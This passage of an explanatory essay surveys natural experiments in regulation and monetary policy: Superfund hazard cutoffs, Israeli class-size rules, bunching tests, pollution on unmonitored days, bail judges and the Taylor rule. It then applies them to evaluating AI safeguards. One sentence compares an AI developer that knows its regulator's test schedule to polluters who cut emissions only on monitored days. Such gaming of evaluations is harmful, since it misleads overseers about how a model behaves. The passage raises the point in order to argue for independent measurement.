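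## Natural experiments in regulation: fixed cutoffs and individual officials

The 200 models are hypothetical, and no AI regulator has yet decided that many real cases. Regulators in other fields have used cutoffs for decades, usually because they lacked the money or staff to act everywhere. Economists have used those cutoffs to estimate the effects of the regulators' actions.

### A hazard score of 28.5

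In 1982 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had a shortlist of 690 dangerous waste sites and enough money to clean up 400. It was setting up Superfund, the federal programme for land poisoned by industrial chemicals, and needed a defensible way to choose. Staff scored each site from 0 to 100, based on how toxic the chemicals were, how easily they could reach people through groundwater, surface water or air, and how many people lived nearby. The cutoff between the 400th and 401st sites fell at 28.5. Sites above it went onto a national priority list in 1983 and became eligible for clean-ups, which cost about $43 million on average.

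Greenstone and Gallagher (2005), in *Does Hazardous Waste Matter?*, used house prices to estimate how much residents valued the clean-ups. They first used the ordinary method, comparing 985 neighbourhoods that contained a listed site with 41,989 that had none nearby and adjusting for measured differences. Between 1980 and 2000, prices rose 4.0 to 6.7 percent more in the neighbourhoods with listed sites. With the fullest set of adjustments, the extra gain within three miles of a site was 10.6 percent. On those figures, the clean-ups were worth more than they cost.

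There were good reasons to distrust this result. In 1980, houses in neighbourhoods with listed sites were already more than 20 percent cheaper than elsewhere, and the two groups of neighbourhoods differed significantly on 22 of 26 characteristics that could affect prices. The estimated gain was also larger within three miles than in the site's own neighbourhood, which is odd because the typical site covers less than 30 acres. For the sites scored in 1982, the estimated gain within three miles ranged from 4.6 to 19.1 percent, depending on which characteristics the regression adjusted for.

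Greenstone and Gallagher then compared only the areas around sites that the EPA had scored in 1982. Their narrowest comparison used the 227 sites with scores between 16.5 and 40.5. Areas on the two sides of the cutoff looked much more alike, and most of the price gain disappeared. Estimates for the sites' own neighbourhoods ranged from 0.7 to 4.7 percent, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. In the most credible comparisons within two or three miles, six of eight estimates were negative and the largest gain was 2.3 percent. Prices would have needed to rise by 13.8 percent within two miles or 5.8 percent within three to repay the cost of a clean-up, and the most reliable comparisons ruled out gains that large.

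The EPA later rescored some of the sites that had missed the cutoff, and some of those then joined the list. The assessors by then knew what score a site needed, so comparing listed with unlisted sites could have brought the confounding back. Greenstone and Gallagher therefore grouped the sites by their first score, whatever happened to them afterwards. A first score above 28.5 raised the chance of listing by 83 percentage points, so they scaled up the price difference to match.

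Superfund suggests that the benefit of a fixed rule doesn't come entirely from announcing it early. The EPA had fixed the scoring method and the number of sites it would list, but nobody could know the cutoff until staff had finished scoring. A site's owner or neighbours therefore couldn't aim for 28.5, and the scores show no pile-up on either side of it. The cutoff was in effect secret, without an auditor having to keep it so. The crudeness of the scores also helped, because the agency regarded scores within four points of each other as indistinguishable, and a site at 27 could easily have been as dangerous as one at 30.

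The study leaves several questions open. Its results apply to sites scoring near 28.5, which may not resemble Love Canal, the New York dump that led to Superfund. House prices also don't reflect health benefits that buyers don't know about. About 40 percent of the unlisted sites had some clean-up, costing roughly $3 million on average, so part of the comparison is between an expensive clean-up and a cheap one. An average over a whole neighbourhood could also hide gains for the nearest houses. Duke University's *The Benefits of Cleaning Superfund Sites* cites a later paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins (2011), whose title refers to "spatially localized benefits". These disagreements are about whose benefits to count and how close to the site to look, which is progress from the ordinary regressions, where the doubt was whether the neighbourhoods were comparable at all.

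### Forty pupils to a class

The twelfth-century scholar Maimonides wrote that a class of more than forty pupils needs two teachers, and Israeli state schools have capped classes at 40 since 1969. If a school has e pupils in a grade and splits them evenly, the rule predicts a class size of

f = e ÷ (int((e − 1) ÷ 40) + 1)

where int means rounding down to a whole number. A grade of 40 pupils makes one class of 40, while a grade of 41 makes two classes averaging 20.5. At 80 pupils the average is back to 40, and at 81 it falls to 27. Predicted class size therefore goes up and down like the teeth of a saw as enrolment grows. If test scores follow the same pattern in reverse, class size is the likely reason, because few other things about a school change direction at 40 and again at 80.

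Angrist and Lavy's 1999 paper, *Using Maimonides' Rule to Estimate the Effect of Class Size*, applied this idea to national tests from 1991 and 1992, with data on about 2,000 classes in each grade. In the raw data, pupils in larger classes did better, because schools with many disadvantaged pupils received extra money and often used it to open more classes. But when Angrist and Lavy used only the differences in class size that came from the rule, they found that each additional pupil lowered fifth-grade reading scores by about 0.275 points on a scale of 100. Eight fewer pupils would therefore raise scores by 2.2 points, or 0.29 standard deviations of the class averages. The effect on fourth-grade reading was about half as large, and the effect on fourth-grade maths was not statistically significant.

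Third graders showed no clear effect from smaller classes. They were tested in 1992, after schools had prepared heavily because the previous year's results were disappointing, and Angrist and Lavy suspected that this preparation had hidden any benefit. Israel's parliament was then debating whether to cap classes at 30 students, which Angrist and Lavy estimated would require about 600 more classes per grade.

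Israel kept the rule, so researchers could later repeat the comparison with far more data. *Maimonides' Rule Redux* (Angrist, Lavy and colleagues, 2019) covered about 240,000 fifth graders tested between 2002 and 2011 and found no effect. The estimates for an additional pupil ranged from −0.03 to 0.03 points, with standard errors of about 0.03 to 0.04, so an effect as large as the 1991 estimate would have been easy to see.

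They also found that schools had been manipulating their enrolment figures. Too many schools reported enrolments just above 40 or 80, and too few just below. The ministry of education paid schools for the number of classes their enrolment called for, so a 41st pupil could bring in funding for an extra class. Ministry circulars warned principals not to move pupils between grades, enrol them in two schools at once or count children living abroad.

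Gaming of this kind could have made small classes look more effective than they were, if the principals who were best at finding a 41st pupil also ran schools with wealthier families. Angrist and colleagues avoided this problem by using the birthdays of all pupils in grades four to six to calculate how many belonged in the fifth grade under the official age rules. The resulting enrolment figures had no spikes at the cutoffs, and the estimated effect of class size was still indistinguishable from zero, though less precise. The 1991 data also had a jump at 41, but leaving out schools with 39 to 41 pupils in the grade only changed the old fifth-grade reading estimate from −0.277 to −0.234. Gaming therefore explains neither the original effect nor its disappearance.

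It is unclear why the results changed. The median class had shrunk from 31 pupils to 28, but the effect was no larger at the beginning of the 2002–2011 period than at the end. Angrist and colleagues now regard the 1991 results as unusual and the null result for third graders as more typical. So even a clean comparison at a cutoff can give a result that doesn't hold up a decade later. Because the rule was fixed, two of the original researchers could discover this by applying the same formula to new data. If officials had set class sizes school by school, for reasons that changed from year to year, a different result in 2011 might only have reflected a change in those reasons.

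### Bunching and the density test

Angrist and colleagues could spot the gaming because the rule was public, so they knew which enrolment figures to check. If a principal persuades an official to grant an extra class as a favour, outsiders can't spot it this way because they don't know which figures would be suspicious.

McCrary's density test turns the search for bunching into a number. An evaluator counts the cases in narrow bands of the score, fits a smooth curve to the counts on each side of the cutoff, and compares the heights at which the two curves reach it:

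θ = ln f₊(c) − ln f₋(c)

Here f₊(c) is the height from above and f₋(c) is the height from below. If nobody adjusts their score, there should be no jump, so θ should be close to zero. If the curves imply 60 schools just above the cutoff and 30 just below it, θ is ln 2, or about 0.69. The evaluator then needs a large number of cases to check whether a gap of that size could be due to chance.

The test is easy to get wrong. Otsu, Xu and Matsushita looked for bunching in the 1991 Israeli data, but Angrist and colleagues point out that they seem to have counted classes instead of schools. A grade of 41 pupils has two classes, so the number of classes jumps at 41 even if every principal is honest. Counting schools gave a smaller but still real jump. The test can also miss gaming if roughly equal numbers of cases move in each direction. A jump means the evaluator has to check the estimate at the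 cutoff, but as the Israeli case shows, it doesn't prove that the estimate is wrong.

Bunching can also be evidence of how much people dislike a rule. US securities law exempts companies from some requirements if their public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors, is small enough. From 1992 to 2008, companies under $25 million could publish shorter reports. Since 2002, those under $75 million have not had to hire an outside auditor to vouch for their internal financial controls. A 2012 law gave newly listed companies under $700 million several further exemptions. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2022) found that companies bunched just below all three limits. They did so only in the years when each limit applied, and they did not bunch at arbitrary values where no rule began.

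The companies mostly stayed small without cutting back their business. Those just under a limit carried more debt and paid more to shareholders than similar companies just above it, but they did not invest less. They were also more likely to release bad news in the quarter when their float was measured under the law, which would tend to lower their share price and therefore the measured float.

To put a price on the rules, Ewens and colleagues reasoned that a company will shrink its float only if doing so costs less than complying. Let k be the cost of complying, L the limit, z the float a company would choose if there were no rule, and Φ the cost of shrinking from z to L. A company that would naturally have a float of $76 million can get under $75 million cheaply, while one at $200 million would have to distort its finances so much that it accepts the rule. Somewhere between them is a company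 for which the two costs are equal:

Φ(z* − L) = k

The size of the pile-up shows roughly where z* lies. Φ comes from earlier research on the cost of carrying too much debt, and k can be calculated from the two. Ewens and colleagues estimated this way that the rules cost the median listed company a total of 4.1 percent of its market value. They also used the estimate to test the popular complaint that regulation is why so few American companies go public. Removing all the estimated costs would have reversed only 7.4 percent of the post-2000 decline in the rate at which venture-backed companies went public.

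The 4.1 percent depends heavily on the estimate of Φ. It is the cost to companies, net of any benefit to them, and doesn't count what investors gain from better reports. So the study answers part of the regime question, namely how the limits changed companies' behavior and what that was worth to them, but it doesn't address the action question. The bunching makes the action question harder to answer, because the companies just below $75 million now include many that took steps to avoid an audit.

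### Pollution on unmonitored days

People can also game a rule by behaving well only while someone is measuring. US counties have to keep fine particles in the air below a national limit, and those that fail face expensive restrictions on local factories and can lose federal highway money. Many of the monitoring stations run only one day in six, which costs about $21,000 a year per station, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. The EPA publishes the calendar of monitoring days before each year begins, so anyone can look up when the monitors will be off.

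*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used 13 years of satellite images to measure particles around these stations every day, including the days when the stations were off. Particle levels were 1.6 percent lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days, a gap about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7 percent in counties whose recent readings had come close to the legal limit, but was almost zero in the same counties after a spell of clean air.

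Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for the gap. Zou also found no gap around stations that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a one-in-six-day station closed. After a closure, pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored, which suggests that somebody had been holding it down on those days rather than moving it to other days. Local governments may have helped coordinate this. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10 percent more likely on monitoring days to issue a public air-quality warning asking residents to pollute less.

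The fixed calendar made the gaming possible, but it also made it measurable. If inspectors had come whenever they suspected a problem, Zou could not have told whether monitored days differed because of the inspectors' suspicions or the polluters' response. Zou also needed the satellite data, because the stations recorded pollution only on days when people had a reason to reduce it. Their records therefore understate pollution, and nothing in them would reveal the error. An AI developer that knows which tests its regulator will run, and when, is in a similar position to these counties, so the regulator would need an independent measure of how the model behaves the rest of the time.

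Unannounced monitoring would remove the incentive, but the EPA preferred a regular cycle because a random one is harder to administer. Gaming can be harder to find where local agencies have more say over their monitors. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, had to develop a statistical method to look for monitors that had been shut down strategically. They applied it to more than 1,300 monitors and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas.

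### The award and the cutoff in Malawi

Bunching and monitoring gaps show that people respond to a rule, but not whether that response outweighs the benefit of the action the rule prescribes. The Malawi scholarship trial allows that comparison because some pupils, chosen at random, faced no cutoff. The exam that decided the awards took place in June 2015, and researchers tested all the pupils again in March 2016.

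Imai and colleagues estimate the effect of receiving the award with an ordinary regression discontinuity within the scholarship group. For the effect of facing the cutoff, they compare scholarship-group pupils who just missed the award with pupils of the same rank in the group that had no scholarship. Neither set of pupils received any money, so the difference between them should come from the offer itself. Adding the two effects gives the total for pupils near the cutoff:

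Δ = τ + θ

where τ is the effect of the award and θ the effect of facing the cutoff. The estimates below are for sixth graders, in units of the later test score, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. The columns use two different windows, or bandwidths, to decide how far from the cutoff to look.

| | Window chosen to fit the whole curve | Window chosen for the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the award (τ) | +0.42 (−1.01 to 1.73) | +0.42 (0.60 to 3.02) |
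| Facing the cutoff (θ) | −1.07 (−1.63 to −0.05) | −1.11 (−2.67 to −1.32) |
| Total (Δ) | −0.66 (−1.67 to 0.71) | −0.69 (−1.26 to 0.89) |

The harm from facing the cutoff is statistically significant with either window, though only just with the first. The benefit of the award is significant only with the second. The estimates of the total effect are negative, but the interval includes zero in both cases, so the scheme may have lowered scores overall or done no net harm. In the second column, two of the estimates lie outside their own intervals. This can happen because the intervals correct for a bias that the estimates do not, but it is also a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

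Other evidence from the trial also points to discouragement. Pupils offered the scholarship reported less motivation to study at the time of the June exam, except for those who were already strong. Their June scores were lower across almost the whole range and higher only at the very top. The loss extended to pupils with little chance of winning. Facing the cutoff lowered later scores by an estimated 0.39 at the 40th percentile and 0.78 at the 80th.

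The weak point is the comparison of equal ranks, which assumes that a pupil who ranked 89th out of 100 with a scholarship on offer would also have ranked 89th without one. If the offer made some pupils work harder and others give up, the order would change, and the comparison would be between different sorts of pupil. Imai and colleagues therefore tried a looser assumption, under which individual pupils can move up or down as long as pupils at the cutoff keep the same rank on average and the movements have no separate connection with later scores. The estimated effect of facing the cutoff is then between −1.50 and −1.07, before allowing for sampling error, so the estimated harm is no smaller than under the stricter assumption.

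A density test would probably not have revealed any of this. Pupils can try harder or give up, but they can't choose their exact exam score, so there is no reason for scores to pile up at the cutoff. Comparing pupils just above and below the cutoff was also a valid way to measure the effect of the award. Measuring the effect of the rule itself required a group of pupils who faced no cutoff. Superfund and the Israeli schools offer no comparable group without the rule, because the same rule applied to every candidate site and every state school.

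### Officials of differing strictness

Decisions made without any rule can be just as easy to evaluate if chance determines which official handles each case. Suppose the regulator with 200 AI models randomly assigns 100 files to a strict official and 100 to a lenient one. Each receives about 50 worrying models and 50 calm ones. The strict official puts safeguards on 45 of the worrying models and 20 of the calm ones, while the lenient official puts them on 25 and 10. With the incident rates from the earlier example, the strict official's models will have 15 incidents on average and the lenient official's will have 19.5.

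The evaluator doesn't need to know which models looked worrying, or why either official did anything. The two piles of files were equally dangerous at the start, so the difference in incidents must come from the difference in safeguards:

effect = (15% − 19.5%) ÷ (65% − 35%) = −15 percentage points

This is the correct average effect for the models that the two officials would disagree about. It is larger than the overall average of 12.5 points because worrying models make up a larger share of the disputed models than of all models.

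Courts have supplied many real cases of this kind. In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) studied more than 400,000 criminal cases in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade County, where bail judges decide quickly and some release far more defendants than others. The duty rota largely determined which judge a defendant saw, so strict and lenient judges saw very similar defendants. The researchers estimated that release before trial lowered the chance of conviction by about 14 percentage points, mainly because released defendants were less likely to plead guilty. The judges followed no cutoff, and the estimate didn't depend on any reasons they gave.

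The method works only if cases are assigned to officials at random or nearly so, which evaluators can partly check by comparing the cases each official received. It fails if a supervisor sends the difficult files to the most experienced official. The official must also affect the outcome only through the decision being studied. Bail judges suit the method because a different judge usually handles the trial. An official regulating AI who imposed safeguards and also advised developers on security would suit it poorly, since the advice might also prevent incidents.

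The stricter official also has to be at least as strict on every kind of case. If one official worries about hacking and the other about biological weapons, each will require safeguards on some models that the other would not. The formula then subtracts the effect on one group of models from the effect on the other, and the result may not describe any group of models. Even when all the conditions hold, the estimate covers only cases on which officials disagree. If both would require safeguards on the most dangerous models, comparing the officials cannot show what safeguards achieve for those models, and a fixed cutoff has the same limitation.

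AI companies' decisions about releasing their models fall far short of these conditions, because each company makes only a handful a year and the same few executives usually make them all. Decisions about which customers get access are more promising. A company that offers a model only to approved users may have thousands of applications to review. If it assigned applications to reviewers at random and recorded each reviewer's decisions, an evaluator could estimate the effect of refusing access, as long as the company could also find out what the rejected applicants did afterwards.

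## Monetary policy: what can be learned from following a rule and from departing from it

A committee of the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, meets about eight times a year to set the federal funds rate, the interest rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. A higher rate tends to slow the economy and bring down inflation, and a lower rate does the reverse. Evaluators can't compare cases on either side of a cutoff here, because the country has only one economy and one federal funds rate at a time. To learn what effects the committee's decisions have, economists have had to work out why it made each one.

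### Why the raw data mislead

Central banks act on forecasts, so whatever prompts a change in interest rates usually affects the economy as well. Suppose a bank foresees that output will fall by 3 percent if it does nothing. It cuts its rate by 2 points, each point raises output by 1 percent, and output falls by only 1 percent. In quiet years the bank leaves its rate alone and output stays level. The cuts work, but anyone who compares years with and without cuts will conclude that cuts reduce output. If the bank had cut by 3 points and offset the slump, output would not have moved, and interest rates would seem to have no effect.

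The same thing happens in real data. In *A New Measure of Monetary Shocks*, Romer and Romer (2004) studied what followed changes in the federal funds rate between 1969 and 1996. After a rise in the rate, prices were higher than they would otherwise have been in each of the next 48 months. Economists call this the price puzzle. It probably happened because the Federal Reserve raised rates when it expected inflation, and some of that inflation then arrived.

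### The Taylor rule

In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula that closely matched how the Federal Reserve had recently been setting rates:

i = π + r* + 0.5(π − π*) + 0.5y

Here i is the interest rate, π is inflation and π* is the inflation target. The neutral real rate, r*, is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows the economy. The output gap, y, is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. If inflation is 3 percent, the target 2 percent, the neutral real rate 2 percent and the output gap 1 percent, the rule gives 3 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 6 percent.

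If the committee sets the rate at 5 percent instead, it has departed from the rule by minus 1 point, a difference economists call a residual. A published rule lets anyone calculate this difference, provided that the bank also publishes its estimates of r* and y, which nobody can observe directly. Without a rule, the claim that the bank set its rate too low is an opinion about what it should have done. The residual also depends on the choice of rule. Giving the output gap a weight of 1 instead of 0.5 raises the prescribed rate to 6.5 percent and changes the residual to minus 1.5 points. If the bank has committed to one formula, evaluators don't have to argue about which to use.

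The residual shows whether the bank followed the rule, but on its own it can't show what effect the interest rate had. The committee may have chosen a low rate of 5 percent because it saw a banking crisis coming. The weak economy that followed would then make the low rate look harmful. To find out what interest rates do, an evaluator needs departures from the rule that had nothing to do with where the economy was heading, and identifying those requires knowing what the bank expected.

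### Taking out the forecast

Romer and Romer found a way to do this even though the Federal Reserve had never published a rule. They first read the records of each meeting, together with internal memos, to establish what rate the committee had intended before the meeting and what rate it intended afterwards. They then collected the Greenbook forecasts, which Federal Reserve staff typically issue six days before each meeting, and estimated how the committee usually responded to them. In simplified form, the equation is

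change in intended rate = usual response to the forecasts + ε

The last term, ε, is the part of the decision that the forecasts don't explain, and Romer and Romer used it as their measure of a monetary policy shock. The method in effect compares meetings at which the outlook was the same but the committee acted differently. If a central bank twice expects output to fall by 3 percent, and output falls by 1 percent after it cuts rates by 2 points but by 2 percent after it cuts them by 1 point, the extra point of cuts raised output by 1 percent.

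They used forecasts for no more than two quarters ahead, partly because the staff prepared these assuming that policy would not change in the very short run. The forecasts therefore describe roughly what the staff expected to happen if the committee left policy unchanged. A forecast that already allowed for the committee's response would have reflected the decision as well as the reason for it.

On average, when the staff raised their growth forecast by 1 point at every horizon, the committee raised its intended rate by 0.29 points. The forecasts explained only 28 percent of the variation in the committee's decisions. Romer and Romer traced the rest to several sources. In the early 1970s, officials believed that a weak economy would do little to reduce inflation, so they set lower rates than their forecasts would usually have implied. In late 1984 and early 1985, they eased policy partly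 because the dollar was strong. By one account, the chairman, Arthur Burns, may have kept policy loose in 1977 in the hope of reappointment. The moods and persuasiveness of the people at the committee's meetings probably also affected its decisions.

With this measure, a shock that raised the rate by 1 percentage point began to reduce industrial production after five months, and production was 4.3 percent lower after about two years. Prices hardly changed for 22 months, then fell steadily and were 6 percent lower after four years. The price puzzle disappeared, and the effect on production was larger and faster than in the estimate based on the actual federal funds rate.

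Committee members might know something that the staff forecasts leave out, which would weaken this method. Romer and Romer checked this for 35 meetings at which members gave their own forecasts. Members' forecasts differed from the staff's by an average of 0.28 percentage points on growth and 0.25 on inflation, so the members don't seem to have had much extra information. Aruoba and Drechsel later extended the method to the text of the documents that staff prepare for the committee, since a written warning may not show up in a numerical forecast.

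Cochrane (2004), in *Comments on "A new measure of monetary shocks"*, argued that Romer and Romer's paper was better than they thought, because the forecasts are "sufficient statistics" for what the Federal Reserve knew. An evaluator doesn't need a list of everything that officials read or worried about. A worry can bias the evaluation only if it helps to predict the outcome, and if it does, it should already have changed the forecast. Keeping a complete record is therefore much less demanding than it first appears, as long as the forecasters are honest and hear about the worries.

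### The odds of each decision

In *Semiparametric Estimates of Monetary Policy Effects*, Angrist, Jordà and Kuersteiner (2013) estimate the probability of each decision the committee could make, given the state of the economy. They then weight each meeting by the inverse of the probability of the decision the committee actually made. This makes economic conditions comparable across meetings where the committee raised, cut or held interest rates, so the evaluator can compare what happened afterwards. The method requires a good model of how the committee decides, but not of how the economy works.

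They found that raising rates slows the economy, but that the Federal Reserve appears much less able to stimulate it by cutting them. The results were similar for the years of the financial crisis and the years before it. Romer and Romer's regressions could not have revealed this difference, because they treat a cut as having the opposite effect of an equally large rise. Two quite different methods therefore lead to the same conclusion that higher rates reduce output, but the estimate of 4.3 percent may be of little use in predicting how much a cut would help.

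### The evidence comes from departures

Both methods depend on the committee acting differently in similar circumstances. If the Federal Reserve had strictly followed a rule based on its forecasts, the forecasts would have explained 100 percent of its decisions instead of 28 percent, leaving Romer and Romer no residual variation to study. A strict rule produces this lack of overlap in any field. Much of what economists know about the effects of interest rates therefore comes from occasions when officials did something unusual, including some that few people would defend. If Burns did keep rates low to win another term, the policy was bad, but it gave economists useful data because a chairman's career plans have little to do with where the economy is heading.

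Even a central bank that always followed its rule would produce some evidence about the effects of policy, because it would sometimes apply the rule to wrong numbers. Suppose the first estimate of the output gap is plus 1 percent and statisticians later revise it to minus 1 percent. The Taylor rule would have set the interest rate at 6 percent instead of 5, an accidental difference of one percentage point. Romer and Romer point out that policy changes caused by such errors can be used to estimate the effects of policy, though their own method removes them. The same principle applies to the noisy blood tests of the South African HIV patients. The bank would have to keep its original figures, because the error can't be identified from the revised ones alone.

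### The Lucas critique

A central bank's departures from its rule show the effects of departing from that rule, but may not show what would happen under a different one. This is the same distinction as the one between the action question and the regime question in AI policy. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships in past data depend on what people expected under the policy of the time, and can break down when the policy changes. For example, an unexpected rate cut might raise employment because firms and workers have already agreed on wages. If the bank then adopted a rule of cutting rates every spring, they would allow for the resulting inflation when setting wages, and the gain in employment would shrink or disappear.

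McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, give conditions under which evidence from departures from one rule can be used to predict the effects of another. Their result covers a broad family of models in which effects add up and grow in proportion to their causes, and in which a policy rule affects people's behavior only through the interest rates it leads them to expect. An evaluator then needs to know the effects of two kinds of departure from the existing rule: surprises in today's rate and news about future rates. The evaluator can combine these departures to reproduce the path of rates that another rule would have led people to expect.

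In an invented example, an oil shock under the existing rule raises inflation by 1.25 points this year and 1 point next year. The evaluator knows from past surprises that raising this year's interest rate by an extra point lowers inflation by 0.5 points this year and 0.25 next year. Past announcements show that promising an extra point next year lowers inflation by 0.25 points this year and 0.5 next year. A stricter rule would keep inflation on target in both years. To match it, the bank has to add 2 points this year and 1 point next year and announce both immediately, which lowers inflation by 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 points this year and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 point next year. The evaluator can therefore work out what the stricter rule would have required, although nobody has tried it.

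Lucas's objection doesn't apply to this calculation, because the announcement gives people the same expectations as the stricter rule would. But the calculation requires evidence about announcements covering every future period that matters, and real data contain only a few kinds of announcement. McKay and Wolf discuss what an evaluator can do with this limited evidence. The result no longer holds if people also respond to a new rule in some other way, for example because it changes their view of the bank's competence.

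### Good times and rule-like times

Economists can compare regimes more directly by checking whether the economy does better when the central bank stays close to a rule. Alex Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, David Papell and Ruxandra Prodan did this for the United States up to 2013. They calculated how far the federal funds rate was from the Taylor rule in each quarter, using the data available at the time, and used a statistical test to divide the years into periods of small and large departures. Measured against the original Taylor rule, the Federal Reserve was rule-like until 1974, discretionary until 1985, rule-like again until 2000 and discretionary after that. Inflation and unemployment, taken together, were closer to desirable levels in the rule-like periods.

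The researchers used a test to choose the dates, so they could not draw the boundaries around years they already knew had gone well. The comparison is still confounded, because the discretionary periods include the oil shocks of the 1970s and the financial crisis of 2008. A central bank can easily follow a rule in calm times, and it has the strongest reasons to depart from one in a crisis, when the economy would do badly under any policy. After 2008, a Taylor rule could prescribe an interest rate well below zero, which the Federal Reserve could not easily set, so the crisis itself caused some of the departures. The finding is therefore weak evidence that following the rule caused the better results.

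The years since 2018 are a slightly harder test, because they include a pandemic and the highest inflation in four decades. In *An Early Retrospective on Monetary Policy in the Powell Era*, Romer and Romer (2026) compare the Federal Reserve's decisions under its chair Jerome Powell with a loose version of the Taylor rule. They measure the outlook by adding how far forecast inflation is above its target to how far forecast unemployment is below its natural, or sustainable, rate. With an inflation target of 2 percent, a natural rate of 4 percent, forecast inflation of 3 percent and forecast unemployment of 3.5 percent, the total is 1.5 points, and the bank should keep its interest rate above neutral. They don't calculate an exact interest rate, because the right weights probably change over time and economists don't agree on one version of the rule.

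Romer and Romer judge policy to have been sound in 2018 and in 2022 and 2023, when it followed this conventional approach, and poor in 2021, when the bank kept its rate near zero while inflation rose. Inflation came down during the turbulent period of sharp rate increases in 2022 and 2023, with historically modest damage to employment. This is slight evidence against the objection that rules succeed only in easy times. But Romer and Romer say that eight years are too few for new estimates of what the policy caused, because so much else affected prices and output, and they ask only whether each decision was reasonable.

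Romer and Romer use recorded forecasts to judge the Federal Reserve's 2021 decisions by what was expected at the time. Most forecasters wrongly expected the inflation to pass quickly, so it would be unfair to blame officials for not knowing what came next. But Romer and Romer point out that the same forecasts showed inflation staying above 2 percent for a good while and unemployment far below its natural rate, which already made an interest rate near zero hard to justify. The Federal Reserve releases its staff forecasts only after five years, so Romer and Romer had to rely on a survey of private forecasters for 2021 onwards.

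### An average with no period

The Federal Reserve had a written policy in 2021, but it was too vague for anyone to evaluate. Brookings' *The Fed does listen* traces the policy to the Fed's long struggle to raise inflation to its 2 percent target. In August 2020 the Fed announced that it would aim for inflation that averaged 2 percent over time. After a long period of low inflation, it would allow inflation to run "moderately above 2 percent for some time". It never specified how many years the average would cover or how much counted as moderate.

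If a central bank targets average inflation without specifying the period, the choice of period can determine whether inflation is judged to be above or below target. With a 2 percent target, if inflation is 1.5 percent for four years and then 3 percent for one, the five-year average is 1.8 percent, slightly below target, while the one-year average is a full point above it. Officials who can choose the period afterwards can describe almost any result as consistent with the policy.

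In September 2020 the committee added guidance on when it would raise its rate from near zero. Romer and Romer report that it expected to wait until inflation had reached 2 percent and was on track to exceed that level moderately for some time, and until employment had reached what the committee judged to be its maximum. An outsider could check only whether inflation had reached 2 percent. Inflation over 12 months reached 2.7 percent in March 2021, but the committee repeated the guidance word for word until December and did not raise the rate until March 2022. Because the decision depended on the committee's own assessment of maximum employment, no one could name a month in which it had failed to follow its guidance.

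The guidance still seems to have affected policy. Romer and Romer conclude that the committee tolerated rising inflation partly because it had promised so firmly to reach both goals. A commitment can thus influence the officials who made it even when it is too vague for outsiders to tell whether they kept it.

The bank dropped the averaging policy in August 2025. *2025 framework update reaction*, by the research group Employ America, quotes Powell's explanation that "the idea of an intentional, moderate inflation overshoot had proved irrelevant", given how far inflation had gone above target. Powell was judging the idea's relevance, which leaves open whether the policy would have worked in the conditions it was meant for. Employ America called removing the idea completely an overreaction.

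The Federal Reserve's *2025 Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* (2025) keeps the 2 percent goal, which the Federal Reserve (2025) said had not been a focus of its review. The statement drops the promise to make up for past shortfalls, so outsiders can compare each year's inflation with 2 percent without guessing an averaging period. But the goal is for the longer run and sets no date by which inflation must return to 2 percent, so even several years above target don't clearly break the commitment.

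### A discipline without a rule

Kevin Warsh, who succeeded Powell in May 2026, has moved further towards discretion. At his first meeting as chair, in June, the committee removed all guidance about future decisions from its statement, according to The Straits Times' *Warsh kicks off new Fed era with sweeping review* (2026). He declined to submit his own interest-rate projection, although other members did, and set up five task forces, including one on communication and one on the bank's approach to inflation.

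In the August speech *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) rejected the suggestion that the chair should at least say how the bank would respond if the data came in high or low. Warsh said economists don't understand the economy well enough to rely on "some simple function like a Taylor rule", and cited Romer and Romer on the harm that guidance may have done in 2021. Instead of a rule, Warsh offered the standard that the committee must be confident underlying inflation is moving towards 2 percent "clearly and at sufficient speed", and otherwise has work to do.

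The committee has since made two decisions under that standard. In September it raised the rate by a quarter of a point, to between 3.75 and 4 percent, and Warsh explained in the *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) that the standard had not been met. In October it left the rate unchanged. In his opening statement that month, Warsh described inflation as too high and above the objective for close to six years, but did not mention the standard. The committee may have had good reasons to wait, and Warsh said it wanted more information. But because the standard doesn't specify how quickly or by how much the committee should respond, outsiders can't tell whether the October decision was consistent with it.

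Warsh said the Federal Reserve can be held accountable for its results, and called this "the only true test of our credibility". Basis Point Insight's *Warsh's Quiet Fed Shifts Uncertainty to Markets* replies that results are an imperfect test because they also depend on shocks the bank doesn't control. It adds that an unstated way of responding to data "is harder to test". The price puzzle supports this objection, since someone who judged the Federal Reserve by results alone would have concluded that raising interest rates causes inflation. OPB's *Fed Chair Warsh signals rate hikes may be needed* (2026) reports that some economists think Warsh could say more about policy without giving away future decisions.

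Warsh's silence makes the compliance question harder to answer, but it affects the action question much less. Romer and Romer's 2004 method relies on the staff's forecast and the committee's decision, both recorded at the time, and doesn't require public guidance. If the staff keep writing forecasts and the bank keeps releasing them after five years, economists will be able to apply the same method to the decisions of 2026.

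### Forecasts and departures in AI policy

AI companies could keep a similar record. Before each release, a company would write down how much harm it expected if it added no safeguards, what its rule required, and what it decided to do. Suppose the rule requires restricted access for any model the company expects to cause more than five serious incidents a year. The company forecasts eight for each of two models but restricts only one, because the staff who check customers' identities don't have time for both. The difference in incidents between the two models is then evidence about the effect of restricted access. If the company had instead restricted one because its engineers privately thought it more dangerous, its forecast for that model should have been higher, and an evaluator would know not to treat the two models as equally dangerous.

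The forecast has to describe what would happen without the safeguards. If a company writes "we expect few incidents" with its safeguards already in mind, an evaluator can't tell how much danger the company expects the safeguards to prevent. Delaying publication, as the Federal Reserve does, would also suit companies that don't want to reveal a model's weaknesses at launch. They could deposit the forecast with an auditor at launch and publish it later, though the Federal Reserve's five-year delay would be far too long for AI models, which go out of date within months.

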